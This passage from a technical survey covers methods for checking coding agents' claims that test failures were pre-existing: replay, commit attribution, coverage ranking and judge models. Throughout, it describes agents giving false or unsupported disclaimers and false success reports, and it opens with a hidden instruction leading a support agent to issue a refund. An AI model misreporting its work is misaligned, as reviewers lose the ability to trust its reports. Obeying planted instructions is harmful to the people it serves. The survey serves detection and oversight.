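One can also remove or change a step in the agent's trajectory, instead of an edit in its patch, and see whether the outcome changes. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents a tool that does this. In one example, a customer-support agent receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The harm occurs when the agent issues the refund, but the mistake was the decision one step earlier.

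To test a step, the tool restores everything the agent had seen up to that point, has the model choose its action again, and lets the run continue to the end. Because the model's choices can vary between runs, the tool repeats this many times and compares how often the bad outcome occurs.

Choosing an early step again also changes every step after it. Even an irrelevant first step may appear to matter, because the rerun gives the agent another chance to make the crucial decision correctly. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which choosing again still makes a statistically clear difference to the outcome, which is more or less settled after that step.

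For steps that cause a failure only in combination, the tool uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit. In T2, an edit's Shapley value is the fraction of all possible orders of adding the eight edits in which that edit makes the test fail. The test fails when the later of e3 and e6 is added, and each is later in half of the orders, so each has a value of 0.5 and the other six edits have zero. If e3 and e6 each broke T2 alone, they would also get 0.5 each, because the earlier one would make the test fail. Shapley values therefore identify the edits involved but don't show whether they act together or independently.

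Shah tested the tool on small artificial models with known causes. When two steps produced a failure only together, the tool estimated their shares at 0.44 and 0.45, and their total was within 0.001 of the correct value. These tests show that the arithmetic works, but not that the tool can explain how real coding agents behave. The demonstrations used simulated tools because repeating a real run could repeat its side effects, such as sending a refund a second time.

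For disclaimers, one could define the bad outcome as a work report that wrongly calls T2's failure "pre-existing". Rerunning the agent from different points, which Shah did not try for this outcome, might then show whether the crucial step was misreading a test log, deciding not to run a baseline, or writing the report.

### Naming a culprit by reading the code

Bisection and delta debugging only work if old versions of the code still run, which can be hard to arrange for a large project. Other tools look for the responsible commit by reading the code without running it. Most of them build on SZZ, a 2005 algorithm named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller. It takes the commit that fixed a bug, looks at the lines the fix deleted, and traces them back to the commits that last changed them. This doesn't work if the fix only adds lines, or if the mistake was in a different file from the fix.

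Three recent tools use language models to overcome these limits:

- *LLMBisect* (2025) collects candidate commits in three ways: from the functions that the fix changed, from the lines most relevant to the bug, and from hints in the fix's message. A model then compares the candidates side by side. The tool named the right commit for 91% of 200 bugs in the Linux kernel. Simply asking a model about each commit, starting with the most recent, was right for only 30.5%.
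- SZZ-Agent, from Risse and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, carries out a binary search in which an agent reads the code at each midpoint and judges whether the bug is present. Risse and Böhme found that the agent did at least as well without the binary search. In this simpler version, it takes short phrases from the fix and searches all the candidates for them.
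- AgentSZZ, from Lyu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSZZ*, gives an agent five tools for searching a project's history, plus instructions based on how developers investigate bugs.

The studies of the latter two report F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged commits that are correct with the share of culprit commits that the tool finds. A perfect score is 1. The two studies used different samples and averaged their results differently, so small differences between their scores mean little.

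| Tool | Linux kernel | GitHub, C and C++ | GitHub, Java | Apache projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SZZ-Agent | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| SZZ-Agent, simpler version | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| AgentSZZ | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

None of these tools can check a disclaimer when the agent makes it, because they all need the commit that fixed the bug, which doesn't exist yet. Much of their accuracy also comes from the fix. When Risse and Böhme withheld both the fix's commit message and its code changes, SZZ-Agent's score on recent kernel bugs fell from 0.81 to 0.48, below the 0.56 of the original 2005 algorithm. They leave open whether failing tests could replace the fix.

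These tools could later help audit disclaimers in bulk. A company could take a year of bug fixes, trace each one to the commit that introduced the bug, and check what the agent reported at the time. The results would need checking, since even the best of these tools is wrong in a substantial minority of cases. The tools also depend on what people and agents write about their own changes. Without commit messages, *LLMBisect*'s accuracy fell from 91% to 71%. An agent that describes a harmful edit as a harmless cleanup could mislead such a tool, as the message about "redundant" line breaks misled Qwen.

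These tools also define the culprit differently. If several commits contribute to a bug, *LLMBisect* treats the last one as the culprit, because that commit makes it possible to trigger the bug. Lyu and colleagues instruct their agent, AgentSZZ, to ignore commits that only expose or trigger an existing bug and look for the one that introduced the faulty logic. If e3 contains a mistake that has no effect until e6 uses it, *LLMBisect* should identify e6 and AgentSZZ should identify e3.

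### When an edit exposes an older bug

If T2 passes without an edit and fails with it, and everything else is the same, then "already failing" and "unrelated to my changes" are both false. The edit itself may still be correct, because the test could be out of date, as in the jsoup example, or the edit could have exposed an existing bug.

*From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (Ho, Le-Cong et al., 2025) describes a case of the latter from univocity-parsers, a Java library that reads data files. When the library hit an error, one of its methods used to throw an exception, which interrupts the program and passes the error up to the calling code. A developer changed the method to return the exception instead, and updated the code that used it. The change was correct, but a separate cleanup method, which the developer hadn't touched, passed errors on only if the cleanup itself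 failed. This hadn't mattered before, because the thrown exception reached the caller anyway. After the change, whenever the cleanup succeeded, the caller received no error, even though the file had not been read properly.

A baseline run, bisection and delta debugging would all correctly identify the developer's change as the cause of the new failure, even though the faulty code was in the cleanup method and was older than the change. An agent that had made this change could have correctly blamed a "pre-existing bug", but it would have been wrong to report a "pre-existing failure", because the test passed until the change.

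The distinction also affects the repair. Undoing the change would make the test pass but only hide the bug in the cleanup method, so the developers changed that method to always pass the error on. Knowing which change triggered a failure is useful even when that change is correct. Ho and colleagues gave models the commit that caused each of 200 regressions, and the best setup repaired 39 of them, 1.6 times as many as the best setup without that information.

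An agent that claims to have exposed an old bug can support the claim by testing the suspect code directly. In this case, it could write a small test that passes an error to the cleanup method and checks whether the error comes out again, then run it on the starting code. The method already exists there, so a failure would be evidence that the bug predates the patch. If the test passes, the agent has no evidence of an older bug, and its own change remains the most likely source of the mistake.

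## Using test coverage to rank or clear the agent's edits

Before starting bisection or delta debugging, a reviewer can often narrow the search by running the test suite once on the finished patch and recording which lines each test runs. This record, called coverage, can support or undermine the claim that a failure is "unrelated to my changes". The reviewer can also use it to rank the edits and choose which one to try removing first.

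An ordinary coverage report shows which lines the whole test suite ran, but not which tests ran each line. In Python, the pytest-cov plugin records coverage separately for each test when run with the option `--cov-context=test`. *Debugging Flaky Tests using Spectrum-based Fault Localization* (Gruber and Fraser, 2023) used this option in its experiments. The reviewer can then use `git diff` to list the lines that each edit added or changed, and look up which tests ran any of them.

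### Clearing a patch that the test never runs

If a failing test runs none of the changed lines, that supports the claim that the agent's edits didn't cause the failure. Coverage is better evidence than file names because it also shows when a test reaches an edited file through several layers of calls.

DeFlaker, a 2018 tool for Java, applies this rule automatically. When a test that used to pass fails after a change, DeFlaker labels the failure flaky if the test ran none of the changed code, so it doesn't need to rerun the test. Gruber and Fraser explain that, for such a test, the software is still the same version. DeFlaker ran in the builds of 96 open-source projects and found 87 previously unknown flaky tests in 10 of them. In a separate experiment on project histories, it labelled 1,874 of 4,846 failures as flaky, with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%. The changes tested all predate coding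 agents, so the false-alarm rate could differ for agents' patches.

The rule can clear a patch, but it can't prove that the patch caused a failure. T2 runs e3, e6 and e7, so the patch may have caused its failure. But T3 might also run one of the edits every time and still fail one run in ten for reasons unrelated to the patch. A baseline run can show whether or not the patch is responsible, so coverage is most useful when the starting code no longer runs or when there is a long list of failures to sort quickly.

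The coverage also has to come from the run that failed. Gruber and Fraser found that 80.3% of flaky tests ran different lines on different runs, as did 11.9% of stable tests. Suppose an agent edits a retry that T3 reaches only when a server is slow. If the reviewer reruns T3 with coverage on and it passes, the record won't include the retry, and the reviewer will wrongly clear the patch. If no coverage exists for the failing run, the reviewer should repeat the test several times, until it fails again if possible, and count a line as covered if any run reached it.

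Gruber and Fraser do the reverse for flaky tests because they want to find the source of the flakiness. They count a line only if every run reached it, since whatever makes the outcome vary must happen before the runs diverge. This ranked the source among the top ten statements for 55.6% of the flaky tests they examined. The method could help locate an edit that made T3 flakier, but it would discard the retry in the example above.

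### What the rule misses

A patch can break a test that runs none of its lines:

| What the agent changed | How the test can still fail |
|---|---|
| A setting | Old code reads the new value |
| A library version | Old code calls a library that now behaves differently |
| A data file or template | Old code loads the altered content |
| Deleted code | The test needs lines that no longer exist, so no tool can record them |
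| A constant at the top of a file | The line runs once when the file loads, before any test starts, so the tool credits it to no test |
| Code that alters shared data | Another test runs the edited code and leaves a changed database behind |
| The set of tests | A new test changes what runs before the old one |

Deletions are easy to overlook because deleted lines cannot appear in coverage of the finished patch. One example is the earlier case where an agent broke eight tests by removing the code that added line breaks to a help text. The remedy is to measure coverage on the starting code too, or to treat the whole surrounding function as changed.

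Shared data and test order are harder to handle. Running every test in many different orders after each change would take a lot of computing time. Li and Shi's tool IncIDFlakies instead analyses the code change to look for tests that have newly become dependent on their order.

When a patch only adds or modifies code inside functions, a reviewer can accept "the test runs none of my changes" as decent evidence that the agent didn't cause the failure. If the patch also touches a settings file, a dependency list or the tests themselves, coverage alone isn't enough to clear it. A baseline run of the full suite would catch most of these cases if it also restores the old settings, libraries and data.

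### Ranking the edits with the Ochiai formula

Spectrum-based fault localization ranks pieces of code by how much more often failing tests run them than passing tests do. The "spectrum" is the table of which tests ran which code. Researchers have proposed many formulas for the ranking. *Ochiai* is the standard one, and *SieveFL* (2026), a paper on finding faults with language models, still calls it the most prominent technique of this kind. For each edit, the score is

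score = ef / √((ef + nf)(ef + ep))

where ef is the number of failing tests that run the edit, nf is the number of failing tests that don't, and ep is the number of passing tests that run it. The score is 1 if every failing test runs the edit and no passing test does. It is 0 if no failing test runs it.

For the patch with eight edits, the reviewer can leave out T1 and T3, because a baseline run and reruns have already explained them. T2 is then the only failing test left to explain.

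| Edit | ef | nf | ep | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 / √(1 × 1) = 1.0 |
| e6 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 / √(1 × 4) = 0.5 |
| e3 | 1 | 0 | 24 | 1 / √(1 × 25) = 0.2 |
| The other five | 0 | 1 | Any | 0 |

The harmless e7 ranks first, ahead of both edits that break the test, because the score measures association rather than cause. With one failing test, ef is 1 and nf is 0 for every edit the test runs, so the formula reduces to 1 / √(1 + ep) and the score depends only on how many passing tests run the edit. If e7 adds a log message in a branch that only T2 reaches, it gets the highest possible score because no passing test runs it. Meanwhile, e3 gets a low score because 24 passing tests run it, although it causes a failure only in combination with e6.

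More failing tests would help. If the patch had broken two tests that both run e6, and only one of them also ran e7, the score for e7 would fall to 0.71 and the score for e6 would rise to 0.63. With three failing tests that all run e6, and still only one that runs e7, e6 would rank above e7, with a score of 0.71 against 0.58.

In *Extending Delta Debugging Minimization for Spectrum-Based Fault Localization*, Kapugama (2026) generates the extra tests from a single failing input. One example program is meant to count the letters "a" and "e" in a word but misses every "e", so it gives the wrong answer for "accurate". Shrinking that word with ddmin produces three more failing inputs ("rate", "te" and "e") and three passing ones ("accu", "ra" and "t").

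On 136 small programs, ranking statements from these inputs was still close to guessing, since a developer would have to inspect a median of about half the lines. When Kapugama also scored the conditions in the code, such as whether an `if` was true, the median fell to 19%. The method needs the right answer for each new input, which Kapugama got from a corrected version of each program. A reviewer investigating a regression could use the starting code instead, as long as the patch wasn't meant to change the behaviour in question.

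A wrong first guess wastes little time, because the reviewer can check it by removing the edit and rerunning the test. T2 still fails without e7, so the reviewer moves on to e6.

### Using the ranking to shorten bisection

An, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Bug Inducing Commits by Combining Fault Localisation and Code Change Histories*, apply the same idea to a project's history. Their tool, Fonte, looks for the commit that introduced a bug and needs coverage only from the current version:

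1. It finds every statement that the failing tests run, and discards all commits that never touched a method containing one of them.
2. It discards commits that changed only comments or layout.
3. It ranks the statements by their Ochiai scores. Each statement then gives a vote to every remaining commit that changed its method. In the best setting, the vote is 1 divided by the statement's rank.
4. It reduces a vote by 10% for each newer candidate commit that changed the same method, because an old mistake would probably have come to light already. A commit's score is the sum of its votes.

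Working with whole methods also lets Fonte deal with missing lines, since the method around a deleted line still has a history.

An and colleagues tested Fonte on 206 real bugs from Defects4J, a standard collection of faults in Java projects. The first two steps cut the list of commits to 11% of its original length on average, without removing the one that introduced the bug. Fonte then ranked that commit first for 32.0% of the bugs and in the top five for 68.9%. Picking at random from the shortened list would have given 1.5% and 32.5%. The best competing method, which compares commits with the text of bug reports and error messages, reached 17.0% and 57.3%. These results may somewhat overstate Fonte's accuracy, because the team chose about a third of the bugs from those with ten or fewer candidate commits left.

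Fonte ranked the right commit first in less than a third of cases, so its top answer isn't reliable enough to assign blame. Its scores are more useful for choosing which version to test next. Fonte's weighted bisection picks the version that halves the total score of the remaining commits, rather than their number.

For T2, the search can treat the eight edits as commits and use their Ochiai scores as weights. Fonte's votes would lead to the same choices. Only e3, e6 and e7 have scores above zero. Version 6, which contains e1 to e6, divides the total most evenly, with 0.7 on one side and 1.0 on the other. T2 fails on version 6, which rules out e7 as the edit where the failure began. It then passes on version 5, leaving e6. The search takes two runs instead of three, even though the ranking put a harmless edit first. Like ordinary bisection, it still misses e3's part in the failure.

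In a simulation on the 206 bugs, weighted bisection needed 6.26 fewer runs on average than a search of the full history, or about 40% of the usual number. Much of the saving comes from the shorter list, since cutting a list to 11% of its length saves any binary search about three runs (log₂(1/0.11) ≈ 3.2). When both kinds of bisection started from the shortened list, the weights saved runs for 65% of the bugs and added runs for 8%, mostly where Fonte had ranked the commit that introduced the bug low. The simulation assumed that the failing test was never flaky.

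The team's trial at SAP HANA, the large database from the study of error messages, is closer to the problem of an agent's patch. SAP HANA's engineers merge a day's commits and test them together, so a failure could come from any of several new changes. In 23 such failures, averaging 18 commits each, Fonte ranked the right commit first in 10 and in the top five in 20. Weighted bisection reduced the number of runs in 18 cases and increased it in three. An and colleagues expected it to cut runs by 32%, which matters because one run can take several hours.

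Fonte relies on coverage, so it misses changes that coverage doesn't record. If a change to a settings file caused the failure, the first step discards that change, and the search will end at the wrong commit. An and colleagues acknowledge that the tool doesn't handle such bugs. A reviewer who uses coverage to shorten the search should therefore keep every edit to settings, dependencies and data as a possible cause.

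### How well the ranking finds real bugs

Other evaluations test whether a method can find the faulty line itself, a more precise target than Fonte's. In *SEMLOC*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran Ochiai on 809 real bugs from 750 Python projects. Each bug was inside a single function that had been identified in advance. Ochiai ranked the faulty line first for 15.7% of the bugs and in the top five for 62.7%. Five other formulas did about as well or worse.

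Many of the failures came from ties. In 185 of the programs, at least half of the lines the tests ran had the same coverage as the faulty one, and Ochiai ranked the faulty line first in only 2.2% of these programs. The dataset is a hard test for coverage because the team selected bugs where a value or condition was wrong but the structure of the code was right. The team also left out bugs where the program crashed on the faulty line, since the error message already points there.

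Language models now locate faults better than coverage alone, but it is hard to know when to trust their answers. *Enhancing LLM-based Fault Localization with a Functionality-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation Framework* (2025) reports a model-based method that beat Ochiai on Defects4J when counting the top one, three or five answers. In the SemLoc study, a model that was given the function, its tests and the error messages ranked the faulty line first for 82.0% of the bugs.

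### Turning a model's reasoning into runtime checks

SemLoc uses a model to generate conditions that should hold at particular points in the code, then checks them as the code runs. In one of its examples, a function that turns a list of numbers into probabilities should first subtract the largest number from each one, but adds it instead. Small inputs still give the right answer, while large ones overflow. All four tests run the same lines in the same order, so coverage doesn't show which line is wrong.

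The model proposes several properties, including these two:

- After the subtraction, no value should be above zero.
- Every returned value should lie between 0 and 1.

SemLoc inserts each property into the program as a check, runs the tests and scores the property by applying the Ochiai formula to its violations. All four tests violate the first property, because the faulty line does the wrong thing even when the final answer is right, so this property scores only 0.71. Only the two failing tests violate the second property, so it scores 1.0. As with e7, the score ranks the wrong candidate first, putting the property that describes a symptom above the one that describes the cause.

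To check a suspect line, SemLoc has the model rewrite it so that the property holds, then reruns the tests. Rewriting the return line doesn't help, but replacing the addition with a subtraction makes all four tests pass, so SemLoc marks the line with the addition as verified.

SemLoc was no more accurate than simply asking the model. Across four models, it ranked the right line first for 81.4% of the bugs, compared with 82.0% for asking. But it helps identify which answers to trust. SemLoc could verify 68.4% of its first answers, and 93.6% of those were correct. When the models rated their own confidence at 0.9 or higher, they were right 84.1% of the time. The advantage disappeared with GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four, whose confident answers were correct 95.6% of the time, compared with 94.7% for its verified ones.

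The rerun matters because the properties are unreliable. Yang, Zhu and colleagues checked them against the corrected programs and found that 51.9% of the properties violated by failing tests were wrong. An agent that supports a disclaimer with "this old function returns an invalid value" may therefore be citing a real violation of a wrong property. Ordinary debugging has no correct version to check properties against, but for a regression, the starting code can partly fill that role. If a property is also violated there while T2 passes, the violation doesn't explain why T2 broke.

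A successful repair also doesn't prove that the repaired code caused the failure. In 19.9% of cases where the model's first answer was the wrong line, a rewrite of that line still made every test pass. An agent could likewise make T2 pass by changing an old function to compensate for e3 and e6, then cite the repair as evidence that the old function was at fault.

### Comparing repeated runs of several agents

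The same statistics can apply to an agent's actions instead of lines of code. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) does this with FAMAS, a tool for systems in which several agents work on one task. In one example, a web-searching agent used a poor query, and every later step relied on the wrong results. When the researchers repeated the task, the failed runs tended to contain the same kind of search, while the successful runs used a better one.

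FAMAS repeats the failed task 20 times. A language model then converts each log into a list of steps, recording which agent acted, what it did and what state resulted. The model also groups steps that differ only in wording. FAMAS scores each step by how often it appears in failed and successful runs, with adjustments for steps that repeat within a run and for agents that rarely act.

On 184 failures with human-labelled causes, FAMAS identified the responsible agent in 57.6% of cases. It identified the exact action in 29.4%, compared with 21.7% for plain Ochiai scores and 14.4% for random guessing. It therefore still chose the wrong action in about 70% of cases. Each diagnosis took an average of 105 minutes, nearly all of it spent repeating the task and processing the logs.

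A single coding session gives FAMAS too little data because it provides only one trajectory with one outcome. If that run failed, every action in it has ef = 1, nf = 0 and ep = 0, so each gets an Ochiai score of 1.0. To tell the actions apart, someone has to restore the original repository and repeat the task, preferably until some runs succeed and others fail. Ge and colleagues found that Tarantula, one of the formulas they tried, identified the right action in only 2.2% of cases, mainly because it gives no useful result when no run succeeds.

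A coding agent that repeats the task may also write a different patch, without e3 or e6. Comparing the runs could show that a certain step tends to precede broken tests on this task, which would help someone improve the agent. But it would not show which edit broke T2 in the session under review, or whether that session's disclaimer was true.

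## Using another model to judge the claim

Baseline runs, bisection and coverage all start from a known failing test. A reviewer often starts from a work report that mentions "pre-existing failures" without naming a test or a command. A second language model, called a judge, can read the report together with the trajectory and connect the two. For the agent with eight edits, it would work as follows:

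1. Find each passage in the report that denies causing a failure.
2. Work out which tests the passage covers. "All three failures" means T1, T2 and T3, but their names may appear only in the output of the last test command.
3. Find every run of those tests in the trajectory, and establish which edits were in place each time.
4. Compare the claim with those runs and return a verdict, quoting the command and output behind it.

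If the agent ran the whole test suite before its first edit, the judge will find the line in the output that lists T2 as passing. That line contradicts the agent's disclaimer about T2, so nobody has to rerun the tests to check it.

A judge also helps with failures that rerunning the tests can't reproduce. Suppose a test timed out because a server was down for an hour. The next day, the test passes both with and without the agent's changes. A judge can still read the error message in the trajectory and check whether other requests to the same server failed around the same time.

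A test run can't settle questions about intent either. In the jsoup example, the patch did cause the failures, but the new behaviour was correct. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) describes judges for this kind of question. Each judge estimates whether the failure is a bug, based on the failing test, its error message and trace, the code change and its inferred purpose. The system takes the median of several judges' scores and passes it to a human reviewer.

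### Matching fixed phrases

A script that searches for set phrases, like the one behind the Claude Code complaint, is much cheaper to run than a judge model, but it misses denials that are worded differently. For example, an agent that writes "I left the totals check alone because it belongs to billing" is denying responsibility without using any of the usual words.

It also flags true statements, such as the carefully checked disclaimer in *ANTE*, and it would flag an admission like "this is not a pre-existing failure, my change caused it".

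Phrase lists can still be good at sorting messages by what they assert. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied simulated customer-service agents that reported success when they had failed. Advani sorted the final messages of 1,730 failed conversations using one list of phrases for claimed success (such as "all set") and another for admitted failure (such as "unable"). In a sample of 200 messages, these labels agreed with a human's 91.5% of the time, while GPT-5's labels agreed with the human's 83.5% of the time. However, the sample excluded the 361 messages (20.9% of the total) that matched both lists or neither.

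Wording also varies between settings and over time. Advani trained simple classifiers to separate false successes from real ones using the words agents wrote. On new tasks of the same kind, one classifier ranked a false success as more suspicious than a real one about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This fell to roughly 70% when the classifier moved between airline and retail conversations, and to 73% when it moved from 2024 models to newer ones. A list of disclaimer phrases would probably need regular updates too.

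A reviewer can combine scripts with a model judge. *LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark of long coding tasks, uses fixed rules to detect 18 kinds of failure and a judge for the six that depend on understanding meaning. To check a disclaimer, a script could list every test command and the edits made before it, and the judge could then interpret the agent's report.

### FaithDetector

FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built on GPT-6 Astra, has the best published results of any judge on coding agents' reports. Its input is a complete work report and the trajectory up to that point, which excludes anything that happened afterwards, such as a user's complaint or the agent's admission of a mistake. It picks out the checkable claims and compares them with the records, guided by the team's four categories of unfaithful claim. It then labels each claim faithful or unfaithful and gives the relevant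 excerpts and its reasons.

For comparison, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the same material and simply asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" They scored both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 reports that people had annotated. The percentages they published imply the counts in this table:

| | FaithDetector | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught (recall) | 421 of 484 (86.98%) | 289 of 484 (59.71%) |
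| Alarms that were correct (precision) | 421 of 463 (90.93%) | 289 of 367 (78.75%) |

The plain prompt missed 195 unfaithful claims, compared with FaithDetector's 63, and raised more false alarms. In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more items only when the user clicked a button. Only FaithDetector caught the difference. The two methods differed in several ways, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the four categories. The same team produced the annotations and the detector, so the two may also share some mistakes.

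Yang and colleagues did not score disclaimers separately, and FaithDetector will probably do worse on them for two reasons. First, the team left out claims that the annotators could not resolve from the records. Many disclaimers cannot be resolved that way because the agent never ran the test on the starting code. Second, FaithDetector has only two labels, so it cannot report that a disclaimer is untested.

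In one false alarm, FaithDetector flagged an agent's claim that installing a project's packages had generated a particular file, because the agent had not checked that the file existed. The annotators accepted the claim. The file was absent beforehand, the installation succeeded, and such an installation normally creates that file. A detector this strict might also call a well-supported disclaimer unfaithful.

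A third label for claims the evidence doesn't settle would help. *VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong et al., 2026) has a judge decide whether the whole trajectory supports a specific hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. "Open" covers weak, incomplete and ambiguous evidence. If the hypothesis is "T2 failed on the starting code", an early test run that lists T2 as passing would contradict it. If the agent never ran T2 before its edits, the right answer would be "open".

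In FeatureArc, Wang and colleagues used judges that had an "unverified" label, and the judges' assessments of the evidence behind a disclaimer nearly always matched a human's. Judges can evidently recognise whether an agent checked its claim, which is easier than deciding whether the claim is true.

### Whether the judge should see the disclaimer

A judge model may believe an agent that confidently denies causing a failure. Advani found a similar problem with claims of success. Five models judged whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks, and none was much better than chance at telling false successes from real ones. When an agent had failed, the judges tended to rate it as less successful if it admitted the failure than if it falsely claimed success. The judges were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current ones may do better.

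In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) tested the effect of an agent's conclusion more precisely. Six agents, each representing a different company, handled a simulated shipment in turn, from certifying the raw material to receiving the goods at a shop. Arslan planted a fault at one of the first five steps, such as a quantity that contradicted earlier records. Each agent filed a report, and if it noticed a problem, it described the evidence and named the step where it suspected the problem had started. An auditor model then read the reports and judged where the fault had entered.

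In 95% of cases, the auditor chose a step that one of the agents had proposed. Arslan then deleted a single clause from the reports, "Suspected origin: step N", and left the rest unchanged. In a further comparison, the auditor read the original documents instead of the reports. These are its accuracy rates when the agents ran on GPT-4.1 Mini:

| What the auditor read | No agent had named the true step | An agent had named the true step |
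|---|---|---|
| Reports with the agents' conclusions | 4.1% | 70.5% |
| The same reports without the conclusions | 45.2% | 55.7% |
| The original documents | 60.3% | 76.7% |

Guessing among the five possible steps would give 20% accuracy, so the agents' wrong conclusions made the auditor much worse than chance. Hiding them raised accuracy elevenfold. But where an agent had been right, hiding its conclusion lowered accuracy by about 15 points. When the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, hiding their conclusions also raised accuracy where they had been wrong, from 8.7% to 35.4%, and lowered it where one had been right, from 80.6% to 71.6%.

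The problem persisted with stronger auditors. With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 as auditors, hiding wrong conclusions improved accuracy by 8.5 to 39.0 points, depending on the auditor and the agents. Hiding correct conclusions reduced accuracy by 1.5 to 30.0 points, although the smallest losses could be due to chance.

Arslan repeated the experiment with a simulated software delivery toolchain, in which six vendors handled source intake, building, testing, static analysis, security scanning and release. When the agents had been wrong, hiding their conclusions from the auditor raised its accuracy from 6.8% to 54.5% with GPT-4.1 Mini agents and from 11.5% to 72.6% with Claude Haiku 4.5 agents. When an agent had been right, accuracy changed by −1.7 and +4.0 points, neither distinguishable from zero. Arslan attributes this to other evidence in these records, which was enough for the auditor to find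 the fault without the agents' conclusions.

Whether to hide the conclusions therefore depends on how often they are wrong:

net effect = P(wrong) × gain when wrong − P(right) × loss when right

In the original experiment with GPT-4.1 Mini agents, the gain was 41 points and the loss was 15, so hiding the conclusions helps if they are wrong more than about a quarter of the time. A larger loss would raise that threshold. Nobody knows how often disclaimers are false, but the toolchain results suggest that hiding them does little harm when the judge has detailed logs.

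The auditor was also poor at rejecting false accusations. It accused nobody in 7,996 cases with no fault and no complaint from any agent. But when an agent raised a false alarm in a faultless case, the auditor blamed an innocent party 34.4% of the time with GPT-4.1 Mini agents and 62.6% with Claude Haiku 4.5 agents. If a coding agent wrongly blames a colleague's edit, a judge that reads only the work report may well repeat the accusation.

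A judge has to know what a disclaimer claims in order to check it, but two models can divide the work. One reads the report and turns "all three failures are pre-existing" into neutral questions, such as "What was T2's result on the starting code, and which command shows it?" The other answers from the commands, edits and outputs, without seeing the agent's commentary. A script then compares the answers with the disclaimer. Arslan proposes something similar for company reports, putting observations and conclusions in separate fields so that the auditor doesn't have to see the conclusions. None of these studies tried this arrangement on disclaimers.

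The questions need to be neutral because a judge may also accept what its instructions imply. In an earlier version of Arslan's experiment, the prompt told the auditor that someone had introduced a defect. The auditor then reported a defect in 62.3% or 83.3% of faultless cases where every agent had been silent, depending on the agents' model. With a neutral prompt, it reported none. "Why was T2 failing before the patch?" would be a bad question because it assumes that T2 was failing.

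Hiding the agent's last message from the judge may not be enough. When Advani removed it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged slightly better and DeepSeek-R1 slightly worse. Giving the judge the original evidence probably matters more. FaithDetector, which had the full record of commands and outputs, performed well even though it saw every claim it was checking. Arslan's auditor did worst when it had only the agents' reports.

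The judge in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) gathers its own evidence. It sees a coding agent's claim and reasoning, but not the agent's patch, test results or other observations. This prevents the outcome from biasing the judge. However, it would be too restrictive for judging most disclaimers, because the agent's test output may be the best evidence that a disclaimer is false.

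### Finding the mistake without a specific claim

A reviewer could also ignore the disclaimer and ask a judge where the session went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard test of this ability, the Who&When benchmark. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems working on questions that often required web searches. For each failure, the judge must name the responsible agent and the decisive step, meaning the earliest one where correcting a mistake would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling the logs, and were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers.

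The best method for identifying the agent that caused a failure gave GPT-4o the whole log at once and was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for identifying the step where the failure began showed it the log one step at a time and was right 14.2% of the time, compared with an average of 11.6% for random guessing. Accuracy was close to zero on the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps.

Results have improved considerably since then. The benchmark has one set of short logs, averaging about nine steps, and one of longer logs:

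| Judge | Correct step, short logs | Correct step, long logs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one step at a time (2025) | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, plain prompt | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% |
| BLADE | 54.0% | 31.0% |
| CORRECT with DuoTrace | 58.7% | 31.0% |

The Opus 5 result comes from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which appears to have used only about half of the logs. In the same test, Claude Opus 4.8 did best on long logs, at 39.3%. *ReCast* (2026) trains a model to represent each step in a way that makes the faulty one stand out. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the best overall result. Its DuoTrace filter, combined with an existing method called CORRECT, identified the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the right step in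 50.0%.

DuoTrace selects the most unusual fifth of the steps and gives the judge only those and the steps next to them. This raised GPT-5's accuracy at identifying the step that caused the failure from 16.3% to 29.9%. The selection could be simpler when the judge is checking an agent's claim that it didn't cause a failure, because the judge mainly needs the test runs, the edits and any changes to the environment.

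*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks how each decision uses earlier information. In one example, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer. An agent can make a false disclaimer in the same way, by misreading a test log that correctly lists T2 as passing. Adding these checks to a map of which steps relied on which improved BLADE's accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points on the four sets of logs where the team measured it.

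A judge can score well despite bad reasoning. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o named the right agent for 59.77% of the long logs but the right step for only 6.90%, so it often blamed the right agent for the wrong reason. A judge can also score well because errors tend to fall at the same position in the log. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that always choosing the last step was right 96% of the time in one set of retail tasks from another benchmark. A judge's verdict on a disclaimer is therefore weak evidence unless it cites a command and output that a reviewer can look up.

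Even the best judges choose the wrong step about half the time. FaithDetector caught 87% of unfaithful claims, but the tests are too different to compare directly. Having a specific claim to check makes the search easier. To check "T2 was already failing", a judge needs only the runs of T2 and the edits before them, and doesn't have to work out what went wrong in the whole session.

### What the record can settle

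A judge can settle a disclaimer only if the trajectory contains the right evidence:

| Disclaimer | The record is enough if it shows | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
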